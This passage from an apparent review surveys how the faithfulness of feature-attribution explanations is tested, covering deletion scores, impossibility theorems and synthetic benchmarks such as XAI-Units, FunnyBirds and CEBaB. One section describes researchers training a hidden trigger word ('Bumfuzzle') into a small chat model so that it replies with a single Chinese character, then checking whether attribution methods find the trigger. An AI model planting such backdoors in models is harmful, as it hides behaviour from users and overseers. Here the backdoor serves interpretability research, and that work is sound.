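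Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion in Picard and colleagues' experiments but, worryingly, this was because about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. About 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion starts with an image that is almost all baseline, so a method does well if it restores a recognisable picture in a few steps. With most baselines, the model confidently labelled even an image made up entirely of the baseline. The baselines that removed the most information also produced the strangest images, and none of the existing ones that Picard and colleagues tested avoided both leftover information and strange images.

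One response is to delete the features from the training data as well and retrain the model, so that it is used to missing features. But Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unifying VXAI* that retraining can change the model in uncontrolled ways. The retrained model is also not the one whose judgement needed explaining.

### How well the scores work

Dembinsky and colleagues' review shows that researchers agree little on how to score explanations. Of the 1,459 articles they examined, 362 proposed a new score or a variant of one. The review sorts the scores from these articles, more than 400 in all, into 41 families. Much of this variety is harmless, because some families measure properties other than faithfulness, such as an explanation's length or the time it takes to compute. But 18 families directly target faithfulness, and the review found no generally accepted way to measure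 it. Few scores come with a threshold for what counts as good. The review found published uses on natural-language explanations, such as rationales, for only two families.

The review catalogues scores without testing them, but other researchers have tested such scores in studies known as meta-evaluations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four and report that they consistently found many widely used scores to be unreliable, with unstable results from one experiment to another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Richard Tomsett and colleagues used reliability tests from psychology and found that scores meant to measure faithfulness did not all measure the same thing.

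Shanklin and colleagues show that three scores can conflict sharply even without noise or damaged inputs. The scores are infidelity and two that are common for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when the tester removes the features an explanation picks out, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those features, so lower is better.

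Their example is a model with four features that gives an input a score of 20. Removing one feature costs 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on which one it is. Infidelity is calculated from these single removals, and the other two scores use each explanation's top two features:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
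| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one score. The last one does best on comprehensiveness because the third and fourth features can substitute for each other. Removing just one of them causes a drop of only 1 or 2 points, depending on which, but removing both causes a drop of 19.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that scores conflict because the meaning of an attribution is unclear. "These features matter most" could mean that the output depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that each feature's attribution value predicts the effect of removing it. They conclude that testers should choose the meaning that fits the explanation's purpose, and then a score that tests it.

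This choice can have legal consequences. US lenders who refuse a loan must state all their principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the largest Shapley values, calculated by comparing the applicant with an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to ranking possible refusal notices by a particular faithfulness score. The proposed method therefore includes a definition of "principal", and Shanklin and colleagues think the law supports only some parts of that definition.

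### The randomisation check

A simpler check is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers step by step, which destroys what a network has learned, and recomputed the explanations. They also trained models on random labels. According to Picard and colleagues, these tests exposed some methods whose heatmaps depended only on the image. Such a heatmap may outline a dog neatly, but it can't show why the model labelled the image "dog".

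Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. A method that reversed the correct ranking of features would pass, because its output would change along with the model. The check also tests the method in general, so it can't show whether the explanation of a particular judgement is right.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some difficulties come from the explanations themselves, so better scores would not remove them. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, ablation, gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the complex one in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

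Let *G* be the class of simple models that can serve as explanations. The distance between the complex model *f* and this class is the smallest worst-case error that any member can achieve over all inputs:

*d*(*f*, *G*) = min over *g* in *G* of [max over *x* of error(*f*, *g*, *x*)]

The theorem is that, however accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least *d*. The proof is that no simple model has a worst-case error below *d*, so the explanation must be wrong by at least that much on some input. Its worst error is therefore at least *d* in any neighbourhood that contains this input.

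For example, the linear formula −3 + 2*a* + 3*b* + 3*c* matches the dim-light judge exactly on the five-point answer and on every answer with one feature missing, but it predicts −3 for a blank answer, which the judge scores 0. The formula −0.75 + 2*a* + 1.5*b* + 1.5*c* is wrong by 0.75 points on all eight possible answers. No linear formula has a smaller worst-case error, so *d* = 0.75.

The theorem assumes little, mainly that the error is zero exactly when the explanation and the model agree. It rules out an explanation that is best in every neighbourhood, but someone who has decided which neighbourhood matters can still get a good explanation there. If the model is as simple as its explanation, *d* is 0 and the theorem rules out nothing. Based on this case, Han and colleagues advise choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were simple enough.

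### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more damaging result, which applies right around the input that the user is asking about. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
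- **Linear:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Both SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear, and their supporters often present such properties as reasons to trust them.

Suppose two judges mark essays by word count alone. Both give 0 to a blank page and 6 to a 500-word essay. The first judge's mark rises steadily with length, while the second's rises to 7 at 400 words and then falls by one point for every 100 extra words. With the blank page as the baseline, any complete method gives length an attribution of 6 for both judges. A student with a 500-word essay can't tell from that attribution whether to write more, because extra words would raise the first judge's mark and lower the second's.

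The theorem generalises this example. A user wants to know which of two ways a model behaves as one feature moves within a small range around its present value, such as whether the output rises or falls. The user may apply any rule to the attribution, including one that involves chance. Let *p*₀ be the rule's lowest probability of being right among models that behave in the first way, and *p*₁ the same for the second way. Then

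*p*₀ + *p*₁ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values, and the baseline must include some outside the small range in question. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. One can then keep a model that depends on a single feature fixed near the input and bend it farther away. This changes the model's average output over the baseline and can give the attribution any value, so a model that rises near the input and one that falls there can receive the same attribution.

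The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. They proved that, for a simple family of curves and certain baselines, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

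Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew the kind of inference the theorem undermines. It took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the study's measure of patient survival. But a feature with zero attribution can still change the output when its value changes, and a feature with a positive attribution can lower the output when its value rises. Agreement among several such methods is not very reassuring either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual mathematical requirements tend to produce similar attributions, so their agreement may reflect the shared requirements.

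The theorem does not show that these attributions are wrong. An attribution of 6 for length correctly measures how much better the essay did than a blank page, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction about a slightly longer essay. The theorem concerns features with a range of values, so it doesn't directly cover features that are either present or absent, such as a citation.

### How much a single explanation can reveal

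Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider someone who knows the general kind of model that made a judgement and has seen its output for one case. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of models that could be the true one less complex, meaning less able to fit random patterns. If the model could be any smooth function, neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative. Knowing the slope at one point rules out many functions, but the rest can still take almost any shape elsewhere. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

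This result covers gradients and counterfactuals, which Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not, but it holds only if the reader knows almost nothing else about the model. Günther and colleagues proved that counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and gradients do if there is also a known limit on how sharply the slope can change. A developer could disclose such limits, or guarantee that an explanation holds for every case in a region around the one explained. Without such a disclosure or guarantee, Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods can satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

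*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when models are trained on strongly correlated features, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) at once. Equally good models can rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next and is therefore not stable. This matters to a company that retrains its automated evaluator every month and wants to give applicants consistent reasons, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining a single judgement made by one fixed model.

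### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model. For a tiny change in one feature, the gradient gives a reliable answer. For a larger change, the user can try random values of the feature within the range of interest. If the output never changes, the user concludes that the feature has no effect there.

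This test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of missing a real effect shrinks with every query. Suppose that the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in the feature, that the range has width δ, and that the feature really can move the output by ε. After *n* queries, the probability of detecting the effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a 5% range and a 1% effect, five queries give a probability of about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features, such as ten pixels in a watermark, require roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%.

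Running that many queries on a large language model would be expensive, but many questions about an LLM judge are much narrower. To find out whether an answer would have scored lower without its citation, a person can delete the citation, edit the sentence so it still reads naturally, and run the judge again, several times if its scores vary.

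## Tests on models whose workings are known by construction

Someone who writes a model by hand knows how it reaches each judgement, so they can compare an attribution with the right answer directly. They work out from the model's formula what each feature should get, run the explanation methods, and measure how far each one is from the expected attribution. The usual measure is the mean squared error:

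error = (1/*n*) Σ (*eᵢ* − *gᵢ*)²

Here *eᵢ* is the credit the method gives feature *i*, and *gᵢ* is the credit it should give. Suppose a judge awards 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for each source. A correct answer with two sources scores 4, and correctness and sources should each get 2. A method that gave correctness 1 and sources 3 would have an error of 1.

*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2020) introduced an early version of this test. Guidotti considered fidelity an insufficient check and proposed generating simple classifiers with a known reason for every decision.

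Even a built-in answer can depend on arbitrary details of the software. The teex guide *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* describes a version of Guidotti's generator that creates a random formula and takes the slope near each case as the expected attribution. It then rescales each feature's attributions to between −1 and 1 across whichever cases the user asks about. In the guide's example, the same case has an expected attribution of (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30) when requested as one of 100 cases, (1, 1, 1, −1) as one of ten, and (1, 1, 1, 1) alone.

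Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that rule-based classifiers like Guidotti's can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs. Gradient methods need a model whose slope they can calculate, such as a neural network.

### Why a known rule in the data is not enough

An easier option is to generate data with a known rule, train a network on them, and assume that the network has learned the rule. DFKI, a German AI research centre, accepts this approach in its catalogue of tests if the data allow only one rationale. It is easy to think that data meet this condition when they do not. In one experiment in *AttributionLab*, the label depended on objects in the centre of an image and at its edge. A network reached 100% accuracy on its training images but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation would assign no importance to the centre, so it would fail a test that assumed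 the network used both.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with correlated features. Suppose the correct label depends only on features A and B, but C closely follows A and D closely follows B. A trained model can use C and D instead and still be very accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues built a generator with independent features, so that no feature can stand in for another. It places cases in ten well-separated clusters, each with its own rule, and each of the 20 features has a one in four chance of mattering in a given cluster. They proved that the most accurate possible model must follow the rule in every cluster. But the proof doesn't cover the logistic regression they trained on such data, which was right only 82% of the time, against 90% for a neural network. A logistic regression also couldn't follow ten different rules, because it gives each feature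 the same weight everywhere. The proof covers the neural network only if no model could beat 90%.

Researchers can avoid this gap by measuring what the trained model uses, as the FunnyBirds image benchmark does, or by setting the weights themselves. *AttributionLab* takes the second approach with a 17-layer image network that counts the pixels of several colours and outputs the most common colour, so every pixel in those colours matters equally. Integrated gradients passed the test when its baseline was the exact near-black shade of the background, but failed with pure black, a common default. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the right pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the answer from those that counted against it.

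The team also used the same network to test scores that need no known answer, such as insertion. They compared insertion's ranking of explanation methods with the true ranking. The correlation was 0.42 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours, but fell to 0.02 when the team made it react unpredictably to them, as trained networks often do.

*AttributionLab* treats a failed test as stronger evidence than a passed one. Most attribution methods are supposed to work on any model of a certain kind, so a single failure refutes that claim, but a pass on one model does little to show that the method works on the others.

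### The XAI-Units benchmark

Lee and colleagues modelled XAI-Units on the unit tests that programmers use to check one small piece of software at a time. Each hand-built network has one kind of behaviour and comes with matching artificial data:

- **Weighted sum:** the output adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.
- **Conflicting features:** one feature cancels another. For example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk of death, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.
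- **Interacting features:** a yes-or-no feature sets the weight of another feature. In a credit score, the weight of salary might depend on whether the applicant is young or old.
- **Pertinent negatives:** a value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero does.
- **Shattered gradients:** a tiny change in the input barely moves the output but sharply changes its slope.
- **Boolean rules:** the output follows a logical rule, such as "true if all the features are true" (AND) or "true if any feature is true" (OR).
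- **Uncertainty:** some features raise the raw score of every class equally, so they can't affect which class the model picks.

For most of these networks, Lee and colleagues find the expected attribution by ablating features to a baseline of zero. When two features affect each other, they ablate them one after the other. Zero has no meaning in the AND and OR networks, where each feature is either 1 (true) or −1 (false), so they split the credit equally among the true features if the output is true, and among the false ones if it is false. The shattered-gradient network has no expected attribution, so they score methods on it by max-sensitivity, which isn't a test against a known answer.

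They ran each method on 1,000 cases and repeated the experiment five times with different random weights. These are the average errors on the hand-built networks:

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting | Interacting | Pertinent negatives | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
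| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding the features in randomly chosen orders. The LIME results are for its plain linear fit.

Gradient times input had an error of 11.9 where almost every other method had no error, but the number alone doesn't show why. The method is known to give zero attribution to any feature whose value is zero, but the published definition of the expected attribution doesn't quite support this flaw as the explanation. With a baseline of zero, removing a feature that is already zero changes nothing, so its expected attribution is also zero and gradient times input gets it right. Either the experiment used a different baseline, or the errors came from features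 with nonzero values.

KernelSHAP did much worse than Shapley sampling on conflicts and logical rules, though both estimate Shapley values. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods that fit a linear model struggle when the network is far from linear. That may be true of LIME, but KernelSHAP's regression gives the exact Shapley values for any model if it uses every combination of features. A more likely cause is that KernelSHAP sampled too few combinations, since the conflicting-features network has 20 features and over a million combinations of them.

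The most useful result was that Lee and colleagues traced a large error in DeepLIFT's explanations to Captum, the popular software library they had used to run it. On the uncertainty network, where the error is the average squared attribution given to the irrelevant features, DeepLIFT's error was 62.9 and every other method's was about 0. DeepLIFT's designers recommend explaining a classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities, then normalising the result by subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. Captum normalised the result for probabilities but not for raw scores.

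Switching to raw scores cut the error to 0.99. The remaining error reflects a real effect of the irrelevant features, which raise the raw score equally for every class. Adding the normalisation as well cut the error to 0. On networks trained for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so someone who tested only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

### How the expected answer favours some methods

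When two features affect each other, the expected attribution depends on which one the designers remove first. XAI-Units uses a different order for conflicts than for interactions, and small examples show how much the order affects the result.

Suppose a judge gives an answer 2 points for citing a study, unless the journal has retracted it. A network can calculate this as ReLU(2*s* − 10*r*), where *s* is 1 if the answer cites a study and *r* is 1 if the journal has retracted it. An answer that cites a retracted study scores 0. XAI-Units calculates the correct attributions by removing the cancelling feature first, which here is the retraction. This raises the score from 0 to 2, so the retraction's attribution is −2. Removing the study then lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the study's attribution is 2.

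Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all return (0, 0) for the study and the retraction, because the neuron stays off all the way from the blank answer to the full one. Shapley values average over the two orders of adding the study and the retraction, which gives (1, −1). The expected values are (2, −2), so the gradient methods have an error of 4 and Shapley values have an error of 1. Similarly, in the benchmark, all three gradient methods have the same error of 0.175, and Shapley sampling has about a third of that. Even exact Shapley values would have some error.

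If the designers had removed the study first, the expected attribution would have been (0, 0), because neither removal would change the score. The gradient methods would then be exactly right, and the Shapley values would be wrong.

For interactions, XAI-Units does use the opposite order. Suppose each unit of salary adds 1 point to an older applicant's credit score and 3 points to a younger applicant's, and the baseline is an older applicant with no salary. A young applicant with 2 units of salary scores 6. Removing the salary first takes away all 6 points, and age then makes no difference, so the expected attribution is 6 for salary and 0 for youth. In the benchmark, the gradient methods had no error on interactions. Shapley values give salary 4 and youth 2 in this example, so they score worse. If the designers had removed youth first, the expected attribution would have been 2 for salary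 and 4 for youth, which is closer to the Shapley values than to 6 and 0.

Neither order is a mistake, but someone who asks why an answer with a source got no points for it would learn more from (2, −2) than from (0, 0), because (2, −2) shows that the retraction cancelled the credit. The gradient methods therefore have a real weakness on conflicts, though the exact error depends on the convention. Lee and colleagues do not present their results as a definitive ranking of methods.

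The convention matters even more in OpenXAI. For logistic regressions, Agarwal and colleagues used the model's coefficients as the expected attribution. On data about home-equity loans, they measured how much the top features in each explanation overlapped with the top coefficients, where 1 is a perfect match. Plain gradients scored 1, LIME 0.91, gradient times input 0.21, SHAP 0.20 and random numbers 0.15.

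The gradient of a logistic regression ranks features in the same order as the model's coefficients, so it always scores 1 on this test. SHAP and gradient times input also take into account the applicant's own values. A feature with a large coefficient may have contributed little to an applicant's score if their value was close to the baseline. SHAP's low score therefore doesn't show that it is almost as bad as guessing. Integrated gradients also scored 1, but only because Agarwal and colleagues had switched off its last step, which multiplies by the input. With that step and a baseline of zero, it would have ranked the features in the same order as gradient times input.

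Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark XAI-Bench in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. They know how the data are distributed, though not how the model works, so for any set of features they can calculate the trained model's average output over all matching cases. They can then use these averages to calculate the true Shapley values. These values are correct for the trained model even if it didn't learn the intended rule, but the amount of computation doubles with every extra feature.

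This version of Shapley values spreads credit among correlated features, and SHAPR, the method that came first on the test, is designed to estimate it. On one network trained on correlated features, SHAPR's attributions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for SHAP, which assumes that features are independent.

Liu and colleagues also imitated a real dataset on wine quality. SHAPR again came first on the Shapley test, scoring 0.95. But it came last of seven on a test that deletes the top-ranked features from the data and retrains the model, scoring 0.55 while random attributions scored 0.70.

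Artificial data also let researchers vary one property at a time. When Liu and colleagues raised the correlation between features from 0 to 0.99, LIME's score on one measure of faithfulness fell by as much as 90%. Features of text such as length, politeness and detail are often correlated, so the same problem could affect explanations of LLM judges.

### From hand-built networks to trained ones

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each on the XAI-Units data. Most methods had larger errors on these networks, but the gradient methods improved on conflicting features. The error of integrated gradients there fell from 0.175 to 0.060, slightly below the 0.068 for Shapley sampling. On pertinent negatives, the error of gradient times input fell from 11.9 to 0.95.

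One suggestion is that a trained network spreads a conflict over many neurons, so a single inactive neuron no longer hides both features. This is plausible, but the trained networks made mistakes on the task, so the expected attributions may not describe them correctly. The comparison can't separate errors in the explanations from errors in the expected attributions.

The large advantage of Shapley sampling on the hand-built conflicts disappeared on small networks trained for the same task, so it may not hold for a large language model. The result also weakens the argument in *AttributionLab* that a method that fails in the laboratory can't be relied on elsewhere. A failure shows that the method can go wrong on some network, but whatever caused it may be rare in trained networks. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its network does not fully resemble a trained one.

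The image tests in XAI-Units use trained networks instead of hand-built models. Lee and colleagues generated 3,000 images of shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trained the networks to recognise the object. In the balanced set, every object appeared equally often with every background, so the background did not help identify the object. In the imbalanced set, some objects appeared more often with certain backgrounds. The score was the share of the attribution that fell on the object.

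With a convolutional network, which processes an image starting from small neighbouring areas, three gradient methods put 94% to 96% of the attribution on the object in the balanced set and 50% to 53% in the imbalanced set. This fall would be expected if the second network relied partly on the background. With a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of an image, the share was only 68% to 71% even in the balanced set. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer spread its attention more widely. The methods may instead be less accurate on transformers, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Lower accuracy on transformers would matter for automated evaluators, since the language models behind them are also transformers.

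### A language model with a trigger word

Nobody can write a useful language model by hand, so Lee and colleagues trained a known rule into an existing one. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". For prompts without the word, they trained it on the original model's replies to keep its other behaviour the same.

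They made two versions, and both reacted to the trigger every time in their tests. The ordinary version still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems, roughly as many as the original model. They trained the other version, which they call deterministic, more aggressively to respond to the trigger, and it solved only 8% of the problems.

A faithful explanation of the one-character reply should point to the trigger word. The score is roughly the share of the positive attribution that went to it:

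| Method | Deterministic version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Ablation suits this rule because it removes one word at a time, leaving the trigger in every altered prompt except the one that tests it. The deterministic version gives its one-character reply whenever the trigger is present, so ablation gives no other word any credit.

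Shapley sampling, LIME and KernelSHAP remove many words at once, so many of their altered prompts lack the trigger. Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores of LIME and KernelSHAP to the non-linearity of the model. But a linear model could match the rule exactly if the trigger counts as one word. The low scores may come from the prompts without the trigger, where the probability of the Chinese character is tiny but can still vary with the rest of the prompt. These methods would credit that variation to other words. Small samples would add noise, because a long prompt has a vast number of possible word combinations.

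Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly because its path runs through points that don't correspond to any word. The model's behaviour there may have little to do with how it treats real text. A score of 0.04 means the method almost entirely missed a word that determined the whole reply.

The result for the ordinary version is harder to explain. It replies normally to prompts without the trigger, so removing the trigger must change its output, yet even ablation gave the trigger only 8% of the credit. Removing any of the other words may also have changed the probability of the reply slightly, and these small effects may have added up over a long prompt. Or the model may have split "Bumfuzzle" into several tokens and still responded to it when one was missing. In either case, knowing that a model follows a rule does not tell us how much its output depends on each word.

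The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, which is mildly reassuring, but they differed clearly only on the version that had lost most of its mathematical ability. The task also favoured ablation, because a single word decided the answer. Many judgements depend on combinations of features, and for these ablation can count the same points more than once, as it did for the dim-light answer.

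## Tests that measure the right answer by intervening on the input

Models that mark essays or screen applicants are typically trained rather than built by hand. To test explanations of such models, researchers can change one component of the input, run the model again, and treat the change in output as the known answer. A faithful explanation should give that component an importance that matches this change.

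Ablation and deletion scores use the same subtraction, but they are computed by blacking out pixels or cutting words, and the damage itself may change the model's output. To avoid this, test designers build their data from components they can remove or replace cleanly.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because a program draws the scene, it can redraw the same bird from the same angle without its beak, with the background filling the gap.

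The training images include birds with missing parts so that the model is used to them. An incomplete bird can fit several species, and the training treats all those species as equally correct.

The known importance of the beak is the fall in the model's raw score for the species when the beak disappears. To get the explanation's figure, Hesse and colleagues add up the attributions of all the pixels in the beak. They then compare how the two sets of figures rank the five parts:

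score = 1/2 + ρ/2

Here ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Random orders would score 0.5 on average. The final result is the average over 500 test images.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation methods and image models. The methods were fairly good at finding the areas that mattered, but all of them were weak at showing how much each part mattered. The ranking of methods also changed from one network to another.

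Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks because removing one part at a time assumes that the parts act separately. This is a strong assumption for these birds, since only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species. By a rough calculation, the tail, wings and beak are enough to identify about four species in five. Removing almost any single part may therefore leave little doubt about the species, so the known answer can have the same saturation problem as ablation.

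### Outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to other kinds of data. Their known answer for each part *j* is its ablation value, *gⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *j*).

They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. Some species differed only in colour, so they dropped the duplicates and kept 47.

To make each time series, they traced the outline of a silhouette and recorded the distance from the centre to each point on it, which gave up to 1,251 numbers. To remove the wings from a series, they removed the wings from the picture and traced the new outline around the same centre. For tables, they trained a network on rows of three numbers.

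They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. Their main score measures the overlap between the explanation *e* and the known answer *g*, with each scaled to add up to 1:

similarity = Σ min(*eⱼ*, *gⱼ*)

If the known answer is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the explanation is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the similarity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect match scores 1. These are the averages:

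| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | **0.98** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | **0.52** | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

RISE hides random portions of the input many times and gives higher scores to the portions that tend to be visible when the output is high. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series. LORE fits a small decision tree to cases near the one it explains.

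No method did well on the silhouettes, and performance varied widely between images. The three gradient-based methods' scores averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. That is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so most scores on individual images must have been near 0 or 1. The average is therefore of little use to someone checking a single explanation.

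The ranking of the methods also depended on the score used. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured how reliably each method ranked important pixels above randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. LIME had the lowest similarity but came first on this measure with 0.93, while Gradient scored 0.50. LIME and KernelSHAP divide a picture into regions before they explain it, which separates the bird from the background, but they assigned importance to the wrong parts of the bird.

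On time series, KernelSHAP's attributions had almost no overlap with the known answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this is because it treated each point on the outline as a separate feature, though neighbouring points depend heavily on each other. They also gave it only a small set of reference cases, to save computing time. The classifier was poor, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.63, but this doesn't invalidate the test, because the known answer describes what the classifier did, including its mistakes.

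### Why Gradient scored 0.98 on tables

Gradient's near-perfect result says more about the known answer than about the method. On pictures, the intervention removes a whole part. On tables, each feature runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowers it by a single step. The known answer is then almost exactly the slope of the output multiplied by the size of the step:

*gⱼ* ≈ 0.01 × ∂*f*/∂*xⱼ*

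Scaling the values to add up to 1 removes the factor of 0.01 and leaves the slope. Gradient calculates the slope directly, so it was almost guaranteed a high score.

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP used zero as their reference value, so they measured something else. The size of the difference is easy to see in the formula that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used to label the rows. A row is positive if

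0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6

Suppose a model's output is the sum on the left, and take a row with the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2:

| Intervention | Share of *x*₁ | Share of *x*₂ | Share of *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by 0.01 | 19% | 54% | 27% |
| Set the feature to zero | 81% | 13% | 6% |

The first feature supplies most of the total, but its curve has nearly levelled off at 0.9, so a small change there has little effect. Both rows of the table are correct, yet their similarity is only 0.38. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would return exactly the shares in the second row. If Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had set features to zero, integrated gradients would have scored 1 on this example and Gradient would have scored poorly.

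The scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison. For a row with all three features at 0.5, the same formula gives known shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An explanation that gave each feature a third of the credit, regardless of the model, would have a similarity of 0.76, higher than the average for integrated gradients.

The small step needs no baseline and keeps every altered row within the normal range, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present as an advantage. But the effect of a 0.01 change doesn't answer an applicant who wants to know why a score is high overall.

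### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Researchers can remove the beak from an image of a bird, but a concept such as politeness or work experience can affect every sentence of a text, so they have to rewrite the text to change it. They also rewrite answers that a reward model has scored in the same way.

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid workers to write edited versions of 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what the reviews said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving the rest alone. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers checked each one, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the concept had changed as intended.

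The known answer for one review is the individual causal concept effect:

individual effect = *f*(rewritten review) − *f*(original review)

The average change in a model's output over many reviews is the causal concept effect, which serves as the known answer for a global explanation. Abraham and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict star ratings. Changing the service from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by an average of 1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 stars in people's own ratings. A faithful explanation of the model has to reflect the 1.42, even though service seems to affect people's ratings less.

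Most of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested did worse than a simple baseline called matching. To predict the effect of better service, the baseline picks another real review that praises the service and matches the original on the other three concepts. It then subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for that review.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had language models rewrite the input texts. On CEBaB, ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.30 to 0.32, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.58 for the matching baseline and 0.52 for an improved version of matching. A small model trained on CEBaB's human edits had the lowest error, 0.28.

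Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum requirement for explanations, order-faithfulness. An explanation method should rank one change above another exactly when its true average effect is larger:

explanation(*C*₁) > explanation(*C*₂) ⇔ effect(*C*₁) > effect(*C*₂)

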